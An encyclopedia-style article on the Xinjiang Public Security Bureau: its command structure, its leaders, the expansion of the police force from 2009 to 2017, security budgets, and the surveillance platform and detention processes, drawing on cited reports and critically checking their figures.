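# The Xinjiang Public Security Bureau: its organization, its growth and its part in the security campaign since 2014

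## What the bureau is and who commands it

The Xinjiang Public Security Bureau is the police authority of the Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region in north-west China. The region borders eight countries and covers about a sixth of China's land, but has only about 1.5 percent of its population. The largest group is the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language and live mainly in the oasis towns and farming villages of the south, around Kashgar, Hotan and Aksu. Kazakhs, who are also Muslim and Turkic-speaking, live mostly in the north, and there are smaller groups of Kyrgyz, Tajiks and Hui (Chinese-speaking Muslims). Han Chinese, the majority in China as a whole, are the second-largest group in Xinjiang and are most numerous in the regional capital, Urumqi, and the other northern cities. Many Uyghurs abroad call the region East Turkistan, a name the Chinese authorities treat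 as separatist.

The regional bureau administers the People's Police, China's ordinary police force, in Xinjiang. Its own work is mostly administrative, and residents usually deal with officers at the county level or below, according to *Policing East Turkistan* (Carrdus 2023), a guide to the region's security forces. The guide's publisher, the Uyghur Human Rights Project, is an advocacy group that describes Chinese policy in Xinjiang as genocide, a charge Beijing rejects. But the guide's account of the bureau's departments draws on the bureau's own website, and little of that account is contentious.

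### Name and origins

In Chinese, the regional body is called a *gong'an ting*, "public security department". The bodies below it, in the prefectures, cities and counties, are called *gong'an ju*, "public security bureaus". US documents drop the distinction. In the US sanctions data reproduced in OpenSanctions' *Xinjiang Public Security Bureau*, even the Chinese version of the main name ends in *ju*, and "Public Security Department" appears only among the aliases. In an English text about Xinjiang, "the Public Security Bureau" may therefore mean the regional headquarters or a county office with a few stations.

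The bureau is a department of the regional government. The Communist Party set up that government as a provincial one on 17 December 1949, soon after taking control of Xinjiang. The province became an autonomous region in 1955. Open sources contain very little about the bureau's own work between 1955 and 2009.

The sources contain somewhat more about the unrest of those years, though mostly about other forces. In a 2018 journal article that Carrdus cites, two Chinese writers list the incidents to which the Production and Construction Corps, the state paramilitary and economic organization in Xinjiang, sent people: Yining in 1962, Urumqi in May 1989, the township of Baren in April 1990, Yining again in February 1997 and Urumqi in July 2009. The Baren incident was an armed Uyghur rising near Kashgar. In Yining, which Uyghurs call Ghulja, the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force separate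 from the bureau, opened fire on demonstrators in 1997 and killed up to 100 of them, by the Uyghur Human Rights Project's count. It is much less clear what the bureau's own officers did in Baren and Yining, and not everything that "the police" did there should be attributed to them.

### From the ministry to the police station

The Ministry of Public Security in Beijing has general authority over the People's Police throughout China. The Xinjiang regional bureau ranks below the ministry and above the bureaus of the region's 14 prefecture-level units: four cities (Urumqi, Karamay, Turpan and Hami), five ordinary prefectures and five autonomous prefectures, each named after a minority. County bureaus are the next level down. The local bureaus run the police stations, including those in townships and villages. Since 2016 these have included thousands of convenience police stations, which are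 small posts with six to 30 officers each. Many of these officers are assistant police on short contracts.

The arrangement described so far is the same in any Chinese province. But senior officers in Xinjiang also take posts outside the police, as deputy principals of schools or as members of the bodies that govern villages and neighbourhoods. Carrdus knows of no other part of China with this practice.

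The bureau divides its work among specialized corps (*zongdui*). Most of the officers that people see on the street belong to the patrol police. Separate corps handle criminal investigation, traffic and narcotics. The Security Management Corps handles public order, identity cards and household registration, the system that ties each Chinese citizen to a place of residence. The Entry and Exit Management Bureau issues, refuses and confiscates passports. Registration and passport work is routine in most countries, but in Xinjiang it gives the police a file on every household and a say in who may leave the country. Security Management officers have also collected information on the relatives of Uyghurs in exile and used it to threaten the exiles, according to unnamed people who spoke to the Uyghur Human Rights Project.

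The Special Police are the armed tactical corps of the People's Police, roughly what Americans call SWAT. The regional bureau commands them, but their officers are based at prefecture and county level. According to one study of the force, which Carrdus summarizes, they have four jobs: standing guard at key points as a deterrent, intervening in crises such as hostage-takings, making dangerous arrests for other corps, and controlling crowds. Their weapons include shotguns, sniper rifles and submachine guns, whereas ordinary People's Police officers do not routinely carry firearms. The region has its own police training school, the Xinjiang Police College in Urumqi.

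The regional Department of State Security, which answers to a different ministry in Beijing, does some of the intelligence work. Hardly anything about the department is public, and Carrdus could not find even its director's name.

### Two lines of command

A police chief in Xinjiang has two sets of superiors. The ministry, through the regional bureau, gives professional direction on matters such as how to run an investigation, how to keep household records and what a given corps is for. The Communist Party committee at the chief's own level controls posts, money and priorities through its Political and Legal Affairs Commission. A county chief therefore answers to the prefecture's police bureau on technical matters and to the county's Party leaders on nearly everything that affects the chief's career.

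The commission directs the police, the prosecutors, the courts and the prisons, and has a committee at every level down to the county. The officer who arrests a suspect and the judge who tries the case therefore answer to the same Party body. In Xinjiang the commission also directs the agencies that run the re-education camps, through a subordinate "Counter-Terrorism and Stability Maintenance Command", and maintains the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the regional data system on residents. Both formally belong to the Party, although the police supply much of the labour.

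Each police bureau also has its own Party committee, and the head of the bureau is usually its secretary. The head of the regional bureau is usually a vice-chairman of the regional government as well. This is a national pattern. Twenty-two provincial police chiefs were also deputy heads of their provincial governments in the summer of 2015, according to Huanqiu's *今年8省调整公安厅长 22位由省级政府副职兼任* (2015), a Chinese news report on that year's changes of police chief. None of the 31 provincial secretaries of the Political and Legal Affairs Commission still doubled as police chief, according to the same report. The last to do so, in Hunan, had just given up the police post. Zhu Lijia, a professor at China's national school of administration, welcomed the separation in the report, arguing that public safety is by law the job of the police and that the commission has little legal basis for doing it. The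 separation did not change the commission's authority over the police.

*高琪局长6月13日12时视频调度会上的讲话*, a transcript from June 2018, shows an order passing down the Party's line of command. In it, a bureau chief named Gao Qi speaks to subordinates by video link at noon on 13 June. (The text gives no year, but it mentions the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's summit in Qingdao, which took place that month.) On 8 June a regional inspection team had made an unannounced visit to a village near the city of Atush with the leaders of Kizilsu prefecture's Party committee. The next day the team reported to Chen Quanguo, then Xinjiang's Party secretary and top politician. Chen wrote an instruction about removing security risks without delay, and Gao read it out word for word on 13 June. The whole sequence took five days, and no step in it needed the ministry. This is a single transcript, which Gao did not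 check, and it cannot show how often this happened.

There is a long-standing dispute over how far Chen was himself carrying out orders from Beijing. In 2018, Batke's *Central and Regional Leadership for Xinjiang Policy in Xi's Second Term* left open whether Chen had originated the harsher measures or was merely the most ruthless official carrying them out. The chain of command cannot settle the question, because the central leadership appoints the Party secretary of a region.

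### Who gives the orders at a street protest

If a crowd gathers outside a county government office in Kashgar prefecture, traffic police will probably arrive first. Carrdus, who takes this scenario from the political scientist Suzanne Scoggins's book *Policing China*, explains that traffic officers are already trained to clear the street at once, so nobody needs to give an order at this stage.

The traffic officers report to the county bureau, whose chief has superiors in both the police and the Party. Through the police hierarchy, the chief can request the Special Police, who come under the regional bureau and have officers in the county and the prefecture. The chief also answers to the county's Political and Legal Affairs Commission, which is part of the Party hierarchy. The Party decides what kind of event this is and how much force it warrants.

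If a crowd turns violent, or seems likely to, the plan is to call in the People's Armed Police. No police chief or county Party secretary can order the Armed Police to deploy against unrest; they can only request it. The request goes up to the Central Military Commission in Beijing, the body under Xi Jinping that commands the armed forces, or possibly to someone who acts for it in Xinjiang. The order then comes down a separate chain of command to the Armed Police unit nearby. At the scene, neither the police commander nor the Armed Police commander is in charge of the other.

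Outsiders do not know what rules the Central Military Commission follows in answering such requests, or how the Special Police and the Armed Police divide crowd control. Still, Scoggins found these arrangements far better organized than those for ordinary crime. In one case that Carrdus repeats from the book, border forces had no regular channel for warning police in nearby cities that drugs might be on the way.

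### The 2018 reform and the forces outside the bureau

The county has lacked power over the Armed Police only since the end of 2017. Before then, local governments could mobilize the force themselves, and the ministry shared command of it. This made responsibility hard to trace. For the Urumqi riots of July 2009, Carrdus can only list who might have sent the Armed Police in: an official of the regional or city government, the ministry, the Political and Legal Affairs Commission at the national or regional level, or the Central Military Commission.

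A reform that took effect on 1 January 2018 gave the Central Military Commission sole command of the People's Armed Police. It was meant to shorten the chain of command, stop local officials from using troops to protect corrupt interests, and curb heavy-handed deployments. It also moved side branches, such as the unit that guarded gold mines, out of the force so that the rest could concentrate on paramilitary work. The regional bureau's chief and the regional Party leaders could no longer call out troops on their own authority, and the Special Police became the heaviest force under the bureau's direct command. The reform did not mean a softer policy in Xinjiang. Batke, who examined the wider reorganization of Party and state bodies that spring, expected slight changes in who coordinated Xinjiang policy but saw no sign that the policy itself would change.

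The Armed Police still patrol on foot and staff checkpoints in Xinjiang, which is one reason witnesses confuse them with the People's Police or, when they wear camouflage, with the army. The names also cause confusion, because the Armed Police have their own commando units called "Special Police", one of them based in Xinjiang, which have no connection to the bureau's corps of that name. The region has at least seven of the Armed Police's "Mobile Detachments", each comparable to an army regiment. Three are in Urumqi, two in Kashgar and one each in Ghulja and Hotan. Most provinces have one, and Beijing has four.

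The total number of Armed Police in Xinjiang is unknown. According to Carrdus's guide, Xinjiang has two provincial-level formations, one for the region and one for the Production and Construction Corps. Carrdus puts such a formation at up to 30,000 troops, so the two would have at most 60,000. Carrdus nevertheless finds an estimate of 200,000 for 2017 plausible, but bases this on counting seven regiment-sized detachments as provincial-level formations. The estimate may still be right, since troops also come in from other provinces.

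The Production and Construction Corps has its own police, separate from the bureau's and the Armed Police. It runs cities and farms across Xinjiang and has its own courts, prosecutors and prisons, organized much like the regional ones. Its militia, made up mostly of Han residents, has also supported the Armed Police outside Corps territory, in Ghulja in 1997 and in Urumqi in 2009. Counts of "police in Xinjiang" can differ a good deal depending on whether they include the Armed Police and the Corps.

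### The chiefs since 2009

In September 2009, two months after the Urumqi riots, Zhu Changjie replaced Liu Yaohua as head of the regional bureau. Zhu had studied agronomy and risen through local government posts in Xinjiang rather than through the police, according to the career outline by Li (2026), in *Former Xinjiang vice-chairman investigated for serious Party violations*. The résumé in 新京报's *打虎！朱昌杰被查* (2026), a Beijing News report on the same inquiry, shows that he was at various times Party secretary of Aksu prefecture, chief and Party secretary of the bureau, vice-chairman of the regional government and deputy secretary of the regional Political and Legal Affairs Commission.

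| Period | Chief of the bureau | Party secretary of the bureau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2009 to February 2017 | Zhu Changjie | Zhu Changjie |
| February 2017 to April 2019 | Wang Mingshan | Huo Liujun |
| April 2019 to January 2021 | Wang Mingshan | Wang Mingshan |
| From January 2021 | Chen Mingguo | Unconfirmed |

One person normally serves as both the bureau's chief and its Party secretary, but two men held the posts from 2017 to 2019, when the mass detentions were at their height. Wang Mingshan, the chief, was a career policeman who had started in Ili in 1986 and run the Urumqi city police from December 2009 to April 2015. Huo Liujun, the Party secretary, had been a deputy chief of the bureau since August 2015 and held the rank of major general in the People's Armed Police. The Party secretary of a Chinese government body normally outranks its head, so Huo was probably the senior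 of the two. How they split the work is not public. Any account of personal responsibility for the bureau's conduct in those two years has to consider both men, and the US government sanctioned both in July 2020.

In September 2020 Wang joined the standing committee of the regional Party committee, the small group that runs Xinjiang. Zheng's *China promotes Xinjiang police chief targeted by US human rights sanctions* reports that an analyst read this promotion as a sign of greater concern about stability. The same month Wang became secretary of the regional Political and Legal Affairs Commission. He remained chief of the bureau until January 2021, so for about four months he led both the commission and the bureau, a combination of posts that the provinces had given up by 2015.

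Chen Mingguo followed Wang in both jobs, as chief in January 2021 and as secretary of the commission in February 2024. It is unconfirmed who has led the bureau since Chen moved up, or who leads it in late 2026. Reports on the 2026 reshuffles deal with the Party posts above it. Caixin's *China Names New Security Chief for Strategic Xinjiang Region* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Wang Gang, an administrator with a background in border trade and energy centres, took over the commission from Chen and joined the standing committee. On 23 October the regional Party committee elected a new standing committee of 14 that did not include Wang Gang. Caixin's report on the vote, *人事观察｜新疆党委换届 喀什书记等新晋常委* (2026), still gave his title as secretary of the commission and did not explain his absence. Either another official is about to take over the commission, or the person who directs Xinjiang's police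 for the Party no longer has a seat among the region's top leaders.

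## How the police force grew between 2009 and 2017

When Zhu Changjie took over the regional bureau in September 2009, Xinjiang probably had fewer police per head than China as a whole. Eight years later it had far more. The region does not publish the size of its force, so nobody outside the government knows the exact number. Most of what outsiders know about the growth comes from job adverts, which Xinjiang's authorities have posted online since 2006. Adrian Zenz, a German researcher on China's ethnic policy, and James Leibold, a China scholar at La Trobe University in Melbourne, gathered the adverts from hundreds of local websites and added up the jobs.

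Zenz and Leibold's count of advertised security posts exists in several versions. *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State* (Zenz and Leibold 2017) gave the first stage-by-stage account. *China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs* (Zenz 2018), testimony submitted to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, includes a later draft with somewhat higher totals. The difference may be partly because the first version left out the Production and Construction Corps. Both versions count posts advertised, not people hired. The "security-related" posts are mostly police jobs but include some in courts and prisons, and exclude the People's Armed Police.

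### From the cities to the villages

Xinjiang hired few police under Wang Lequan, its Party secretary from 1994 to 2010, despite his reputation for harsh rule. The region advertised about 450 police posts a year from 2003 to 2005, then 1,099 in 2006, 1,547 in 2007 and 2,919 in 2008, the year of the Tibetan uprising and the Beijing Olympics.

On 5 July 2009 ethnic rioting broke out in Urumqi, and the forces in the city could not stop it. Order returned only after Beijing flew in nearly 30,000 Armed Police and Special Police from 31 cities. According to Carrdus, witnesses reported that Special Police fired live rounds into crowds. The region had some Special Police of its own, but too few for an emergency on this scale. In December 2009 it advertised 2,655 Special Police posts, its first local recruitment for the corps.

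Special Police are expensive to train and equip, and the region also needed ordinary officers. Zhang Chunxian, who replaced Wang in April 2010, kept hiring. The region advertised 17,352 security posts in 2009–2011, up from 8,647 in the previous three years, and most of the new posts were in Urumqi and other large cities.

In 2012 police recruitment shifted towards the countryside. Officials had concluded that Uyghur migrants from the rural south were behind the Urumqi violence, and they wanted more police in place before the Party's national congress that autumn. The region advertised 12,030 security jobs that year. About 7,700 were at police sub-stations, which are small stations in villages and neighbourhoods, and 71 percent of these jobs were in areas where Uyghurs made up at least 40 percent of the population. In 2009 such areas had received 40 percent of all security jobs.

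The sub-stations were part of a scheme called "one village, one policeman", which richer eastern provinces had introduced a decade earlier. Under the scheme, one officer leads up to three assistant police in each village. The 2012 intake included 955 assistant posts, the first that Xinjiang had advertised. Assistants cost less than regular officers, their contracts are easier to end, and local governments set their pay. Over the next five years, the region came to rely on them for most of its police expansion.

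### The attacks of 2013–2014 and the Strike Hard campaign

Several attacks then brought the violence to national attention. In October 2013 a car attack struck central Beijing. In March 2014 assailants killed 29 civilians at the railway station in Kunming, in south-west China. On 30 April an attack at Urumqi's railway station left three people dead, and on 22 May attackers drove two vehicles through a street market in the city, throwing explosives. Early reports gave 31 dead in the market. The later official figure was 39, and RSIS's *China Detains More Than 200 Suspected Separatists in Xinjiang, State Media Says* (2014) gives 43, evidently because it includes four attackers. (Zenz and Leibold's articles date the market attack to April, apparently confusing it with the one at the station.)

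The Strike Hard campaign in Xinjiang began the next day, Friday 23 May 2014. *Xinjiang starts campaign against terrorist violence* (Xinhua 2014), issued by the state news agency late that evening, reports that it was already under way. *Anti-terror campaign launched* (Cui, Gao and Zhang 2014), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the regional launch a day later, but it came out on 26 May and Xinhua's report is the earlier record. The China Daily article mainly covers the nationwide campaign, which the Ministry of Public Security announced to police chiefs by video link on Sunday 25 May. Sources that give 25 May as the starting date usually mean this national campaign. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch translates the Strike Hard campaign's full official name as the "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism".

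The campaign, which was due to last until June 2015, changed the kind of staff the police wanted more than the number. By Zenz and Leibold's first count, the region advertised just over 10,000 security posts in 2014 and 9,314 in 2015, fewer in each year than in 2012. But nearly 6,000 of the 2014 posts were for assistants and other low-paid contract staff. The region also advertised new types of job, seeking people to watch video feeds in 2014 and to monitor the internet in 2015.

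Many of these recruits worked in what officials call grid-style social management. A city divides its neighbourhoods into small zones, or grids, and gives each one a team that patrols it, watches its cameras and reports anything suspicious. Beijing and Shanghai tried the system in the early 2000s. Urumqi divided its 875 neighbourhood communities into 6,281 grids, and an estimated 86,000 people took part, including police, assistants and volunteers in red armbands. By 2016 the city had more than 160,000 security cameras and 1,000 staff to watch them around the clock. If those staff worked in three shifts, each had nearly 500 cameras to watch. This supports Zenz's view that official claims overstated the technology and that the system still depended on large numbers of people on the street.

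### Chen Quanguo and the convenience police stations

The main expansion came after Chen Quanguo became Xinjiang's Party secretary in August 2016, two years after the Strike Hard campaign began. In the next 12 months the region advertised 100,680 security posts, compared with 64,505 in the whole decade before. About 86 percent of the new posts were for assistant police, and most of these were connected with the new convenience police stations.

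Chen, a former soldier, brought the idea from Tibet, where he had been Party secretary since 2011. Within two months of taking that job he had ordered street-corner police posts for Lhasa, the capital. By August 2012 the city had 161 of them, no more than 500 metres apart, and by 2016 Tibet as a whole had over 700, according to China Brief's *Chen Quanguo*, a 2017 article by Zenz and Leibold. Xinjiang built ten times as many in less than a year. Its population is about seven times Tibet's, so the difference per head was smaller: about 32 stations per 100,000 people against 22. (The article prints 323 and 216, which are the rates per million.)

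Each station has its own zone to watch within the grid system. In the dense centres of Urumqi and Kashgar, the stations stand 300 to 500 metres apart. A resident quoted in Amnesty International's *Like we were enemies in a war* remembered one every 200 to 300 metres, with five or six going up near home in a very short time. Most are bulletproof concrete buildings. They are called "convenience" stations because they offer passers-by first aid, umbrellas and phone charging. One model for them was the Japanese *kōban*, or police box.

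The number of staff at each station depended on its size. Hotan prefecture had 1,130 stations with six officers each, who worked 12-hour shifts in groups of three. In Aksu, the quota was 20 to 30 per station, depending on whether it had one, two or three floors. Assistants did most of the work, patrolling the zone, staffing nearby checkpoints, and checking identity cards and phones. Chen wanted them to reach any trouble in under a minute.

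Zenz repeats an estimate that Xinjiang had built or renovated about 7,300 police stations by March 2017. The estimate comes from a trade-press item about heating and cooling equipment for the stations, so it may include some that were not yet open. It is still better supported than the "tens of thousands" in the first article Zenz co-wrote on the subject.

The stations went up across the region. Only 35.5 percent of the posts advertised in 2016–2017 were for areas at least 40 percent Uyghur, which was half the share in the 2012 recruitment for sub-stations. Han residents therefore lived with the checkpoints too, and some told Zenz and Leibold that they wanted to leave.

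It is hard to say how much the stations reduced violence. The last major attack known to Zenz and Leibold, a stabbing at a coal mine that left 50 people dead, took place in September 2015, nearly a year before Chen arrived, so major attacks had apparently stopped before the stations opened. Smaller attacks continued. In February 2017, five bystanders died in a stabbing in Pishan county before armed police shot the three attackers, and local media praised the stations for their fast response.

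### What the budgets show

Xinjiang's spending on domestic security nearly doubled in a year, from 30.05 billion yuan in 2016 to 57.95 billion in 2017, according to *China's Domestic Security Spending*, Zenz's analysis of official accounts in China Brief. In 2007 it had been 5.45 billion. Before 2009 the region spent barely more per head than the average province. In 2017 it spent 2,417 yuan per head, more than three times the average of 763.

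"Domestic security" covers courts, prosecutors and prisons as well as police. For the years in between, The National Interest's *How Xinjiang Has Transformed China’s Counterterrorism Policies* gives figures for public security alone: 1.54 billion yuan in 2009, 2.89 billion in 2010, about 6 billion in 2014 and a planned 6.7 billion in 2015. These figures look too low for the whole region's police. They may cover only the regional government's own budget, since prefectures and counties pay for most security work. They are useful for showing the trend after the riots, but not for filling gaps in the domestic security series.

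Security spending nearly doubled in 2017. China Brief's *Xinjiang’s Re-Education and Securitization Campaign* shows that the budget lines that pay for almost all security construction rose by nearly 20 billion yuan, while the line for police pay and benefits rose little. Much of that construction was probably for re-education camps.

A rough calculation from the job adverts also suggests that hiring police assistants accounted for only a small part of the budget increase. If three-quarters of the assistant posts advertised in Chen's first year had been filled for 12 months at the average advertised wage of 4,700 yuan a month, they would have cost about 3.5 billion yuan, an eighth of the increase. The budget is therefore good evidence of a security build-up, but it doesn't reliably show how many police Xinjiang had.

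### How large the force became

Zenz and Leibold estimated the number of police from the adverts, starting with a base of 21,480 officers in 2007. That base is itself an estimate. They took the national number of police per head and reduced it by a quarter, because an earlier scholar, Yitzhak Shichor, had judged that Xinjiang was less heavily policed than the rest of China.

Between 2008 and August 2017 the region advertised about 140,000 police posts. The draft estimates that the force grew to 112,886 police, or 478 per 100,000 residents. This estimate assumes that 75 percent of the posts were filled, which adds 105,029 people, and subtracts 3 percent a year for retirements, deaths and other departures.

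The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that 75 percent of advertised posts were filled. The paper calls this conservative, which is true for regular officers, since Xinjiang filled 88 percent of those posts in 2015. But most of the adverts were for assistants, and in the samples reported in China Brief the region filled only 70 percent of assistant posts. The rate was also falling, from 86 percent across nine intakes in 2016 to an average of 63 percent across 12 in 2017, when some intakes for convenience stations filled only 38 to 41 percent. The table shows the estimate at different fill rates, assuming in each case that departures removed about 11 percent of the force over the decade.

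| Share of posts filled | Recruits | Recruits plus base of 21,480 | After departures | Police per 100,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 percent | 105,029 | 126,509 | 112,886 | 478 |
| 70 percent | about 98,000 | about 119,500 | about 107,000 | about 450 |
| 50 percent | about 70,000 | about 91,500 | about 82,000 | about 345 |

The draft compares Xinjiang with East Germany, which had about 453 regular police per 100,000 people in 1989, and with Hong Kong, which had 409 in 2017. Xinjiang is level with East Germany if the assumed figure is 70 percent, but well below both if it is 50 percent. The more striking comparison, with East Germany, therefore depends on a few percentage points in an assumption based on small samples.

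The comparison with the rest of China is more reliable, although it contains an error. The draft gives a national force of 2.625 million and a national rate of 212 officers per 100,000 people. In a population of about 1.37 billion, 2.625 million officers is a rate of 191, and a rate of 212 would require about 2.9 million officers. *Securitizing Xinjiang* (Zenz and Leibold 2019), the published version, evidently kept the figure of 212, since Carrdus cites it from there. If 191 is right, Xinjiang had 2.5 times the national rate rather than 2.3 times. Even if only half the posts were filled, it would still have had at least 1.6 times the national rate.

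The figure of 478 already includes assistant police, so the summary at the start of Carrdus's guide counts them twice when it adds "up to 70,000" assistants. The 70,000 is also a count of job adverts (69,667 between January and September 2017), not of serving assistants. Even so, Xinjiang advertised about 40 times as many assistant posts per head of population in those months as the coastal provinces of Guangdong and Fujian.

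### Why many recruits were Uyghurs

For a young villager in the south, an assistant's job was one of the best available. It typically paid 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, with social insurance, and required only a middle-school or high-school education, whereas regular government posts required a degree. The average advertised wage was about 56,000 yuan a year, while disposable income in Kashgar prefecture was 11,273 yuan per head in 2016. Other work was also getting scarcer, partly because the security measures were driving businesses out.

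Some recruits had reasons besides money. Under Chen, Uyghurs from southern villages could not easily get a permit to live or work in a city, and a police job was a way around that. Zenz cites two researchers with local contacts who said that others hoped a uniform would protect them from persecution later. Recruiting Uyghurs also suited the authorities, because it gave work to people they regarded as a risk and had Uyghurs watch other Uyghurs.

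Assistant police worked long hours, and superiors could withhold a bonus that made up a large part of their pay. The job could also be hard to leave. Several of Zenz's sources said that officers threatened to send minority recruits to re-education camps if they tried to resign. The only case described in any detail is that of an assistant in Kizilsu prefecture who asked for help on a legal advice website in February 2018. The post is no longer online. Carrdus's guide repeats these reports, but its section on assistant police relies on Zenz and Leibold's article, so it is not independent evidence for them.

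No one has shown what share of the whole force was Uyghur. The only figure, 83.2 percent, comes from three recruitment drives in Kashgar prefecture in 2015 and 2016, and Zenz calls the sample unrepresentative. Kashgar is overwhelmingly Uyghur, so almost any local hiring would produce a high share. Visitors noticed many more Uyghur officers in Urumqi, Turpan and Kashgar by 2018, which suggests that the police were also recruiting many Uyghurs outside Kashgar.

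### After 2017

No comparable count of police adverts appears to exist for the years after 2017, and the low fill rates of that year suggest that such hiring could not have continued for long. The estimate of 478 per 100,000 describes the force in August 2017, but later writers often repeat it as if it were current.

Only scattered accounts describe what happened to the stations. *The Police Region of Xinjiang* (Chang 2020) quotes an assistant officer in northern Xinjiang who described checkpoints every 500 metres in Urumqi, each with over two dozen officers. Four checkpoints together patrolled one area, and an alarm at any of them would bring some 50 officers from the other three.

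Kang, a visiting Associated Press reporter, wrote in *Terror & tourism* that by October 2021 the authorities had scaled back many of the most visible controls. The version of the report in the Taipei Times (2021) adds that many checkpoints and police stations had gone. Neither version gives a number. Kang did not see the change as a political thaw, because Uyghurs still found it nearly impossible to get a passport. Human Rights Watch's *China* (August 2026) describes the repression as a decade long.

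Security spending did not fall in the same way. According to official budget figures, Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang together spent over three times as much per head on internal security in 2022 as the rest of China, up from 2.8 times in 2012, although this is an average for the three regions and not a figure for Xinjiang alone. While police stations were disappearing from some of Xinjiang's streets, the Ministry of Public Security was extending the idea elsewhere. A three-year plan that Carrdus cites called for a police station in every rural village or urban grid block in China by the end of 2025.

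## How the police selected, investigated and detained people

Much of the enlarged force's work was keeping records. Officers at checkpoints and convenience police stations recorded who passed and what was on their phones, while other officials recorded who lived in each house and how they behaved. The records went into the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which sent names back to local officials to investigate. Some of those investigated stayed free, some were sent to re-education camps without charge, and others were sent to prison. Nearly all the detailed evidence about this process dates from 2016 to 2019.

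### What the authorities recorded

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes the record-keeping in the most detail. The group obtained a copy of the mobile app that police and other officials used to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineered it. They had no username and never logged in or saw the central system, so their findings come from the app's screens and source code.

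The app has fields for a person's height, blood type, political affiliation, religious status and activities abroad, and links every entry to the person's national identity card number. The platform also appears to receive data from checkpoints, parcel deliveries, electricity meters, cameras (some with facial recognition) and devices that pick up the addresses of nearby phones and computers. Separately, the authorities collected DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65.

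Other officials gathered some of this information for the police. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit people at home, and in December 2017 they sent more than a million to spend a week living with mainly rural families, according to OHCHR (2022), the UN human rights office. Human Rights Watch found that these visitors entered what they learned into apps that sent it to the platform.

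Former residents said police and other officials routinely checked their phones without a warrant or explanation. A driver who left Xinjiang in 2017 told Human Rights Watch that Special Police officers at a traffic stop demanded the driver's phone, plugged it in and handed it back after five minutes. The driver said people were frightened because they did not know which apps or files the police had banned.

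### How the platform flagged people

Much of the platform seemed to run on simple rules. For instance, if the person driving a car was not its registered owner, the platform prompted an officer to investigate. The app listed 36 types of people for special attention. A few were obviously connected with security, such as relatives of people who had blown themselves up. Others included people who had returned from abroad, had more children than the law allowed, used an unusual amount of electricity or seldom used the front door. Officials also had to look for 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp.

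Under these broad rules, the authorities flagged 1,869,310 people, about 7 percent of Xinjiang's population, between July 2016 and June 2017 for using Zapya, an app for passing files between phones, according to The Strategist, the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). Most of them cannot have been detained for it, but some people were. Radio Free Asia's *Report documents extensive grassroots policing of Uyghurs in Xinjiang* describes a case from ASPI's research in which the authorities caught an 18-year-old in Urumqi using a file-sharing app in 2017 and then interned the teenager. Neighbourhood officials visited the teenager's family six times in one week the following February.

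The China Cables are classified documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019. They consist of a long telegram on running the camps and four shorter bulletins (Zenz 2022, *The Xinjiang Police Files*). According to one bulletin, the platform flagged more than 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang between 19 and 25 June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 people to camps that week and put 706 under criminal detention, a ratio of about 22 to 1. It is hard to know how typical the week was.

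Human Rights Watch and ASPI disagree about who ran the platform. Human Rights Watch names the Public Security Bureau, while ASPI names the Party's Political and Legal Affairs Commission. In other provinces, such commissions coordinate the security agencies but have little operational power of their own (The Japan Times, 2021). ASPI probably had the better evidence. Its researchers used police records and budget documents from Chinese government websites, according to Al Jazeera's *Xinjiang's 'architecture of repression' targets Muslim Uighurs*, whereas Human Rights Watch had the app and some procurement notices. The main telegram in the China Cables also came from the commission, signed by its secretary, Zhu Hailun. The two accounts are compatible if the commission directed the system and the police did most of the daily work.

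The regional bureau held its own surveillance data. A database that an anonymous source obtained from police networks in 2019 contains about 250 million entries from the regional bureau and the Urumqi city police, including records from checkpoints and police meetings.

### From a name to a camp or a prison

When a person was flagged, a local officer or official visited them, asked about relatives and contacts abroad, and sometimes searched their phone. The officer or official then recorded on a form whether the person seemed suspicious and needed further investigation. The app scored officials on how they carried out these tasks, and the campaign also led to the detention of officials whom their superiors thought disloyal. Clearing a suspect was therefore probably riskier for an officer than reporting one.

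The table shows who makes each decision. The entries on camps and arrests follow OHCHR's reading of Chinese law, including regional rules from October 2018.

| Decision | Who makes it |
| --- | --- |
| Which names to send out for investigation | The Party commission, through the platform |
| Whether a person seems suspicious | The local officer or official who investigates |
| Camp, for acts too minor to be a crime | The police |
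| Camp, in place of criminal punishment | The prosecutors |
| Camp, after a prison term | A court |
| Formal arrest | The prosecutors, after up to 37 days in police custody |
| Prison sentence | A court |

The police began sending people to camps on a large scale in April 2017, about a year and a half before there were rules on the camps. Until then, they had no apparent legal basis for doing so. Even the later rules set no maximum stay and no criteria for release.

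OHCHR interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge of Xinjiang, 26 of whom had been detainees or had worked in the facilities. Former camp detainees said the police had usually taken them there, often after a long interrogation at a police station. None had a lawyer or felt able to challenge the decision. Some heard only that they were on a list or that there was a quota to fill. The detainees generally spent two to 18 months in the camps.

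The boundary between camp and criminal court was unclear. Some interviewees described "sentencing" sessions inside the camps, without lawyers, where they had to choose their offences from a list of 75 or 72. The authorities apparently later waived the prison terms, often shortly before release. But officials could still use the threat of prison to control people after their release.

Xinjiang's courts sentenced 86,655 people to five years or more in prison in 2017, over ten times the 8,136 of the year before. Such sentences made up 87 percent of that year's total. OHCHR puts the share before 2017 at 10.8 percent, but its own figures for 2016 work out at 27 percent. Chinese Human Rights Defenders, an advocacy group, calculated from official statistics that about 20 percent of all arrests in China in 2017 took place in Xinjiang, which has about 1.5 percent of the country's population. These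 figures cover all crimes, and the government has not published separate figures for terrorism cases.

A court was unlikely to correct a mistake by the police. Chinese courts convict 99.9 percent of defendants, and the judges answer to the same Party commission as the police.

### The Xinjiang Police Files

The most detailed evidence of the process comes from tens of thousands of files that an anonymous hacker copied from police computers in two counties, Konasheher near Kashgar and Tekes in the north-west. The hacker gave the files to Zenz, who says the hacker acted alone and set no conditions. The files run to the end of 2018 and include speeches, camp instructions, spreadsheets of residents and more than 5,000 photographs of people the Konasheher police had brought in.

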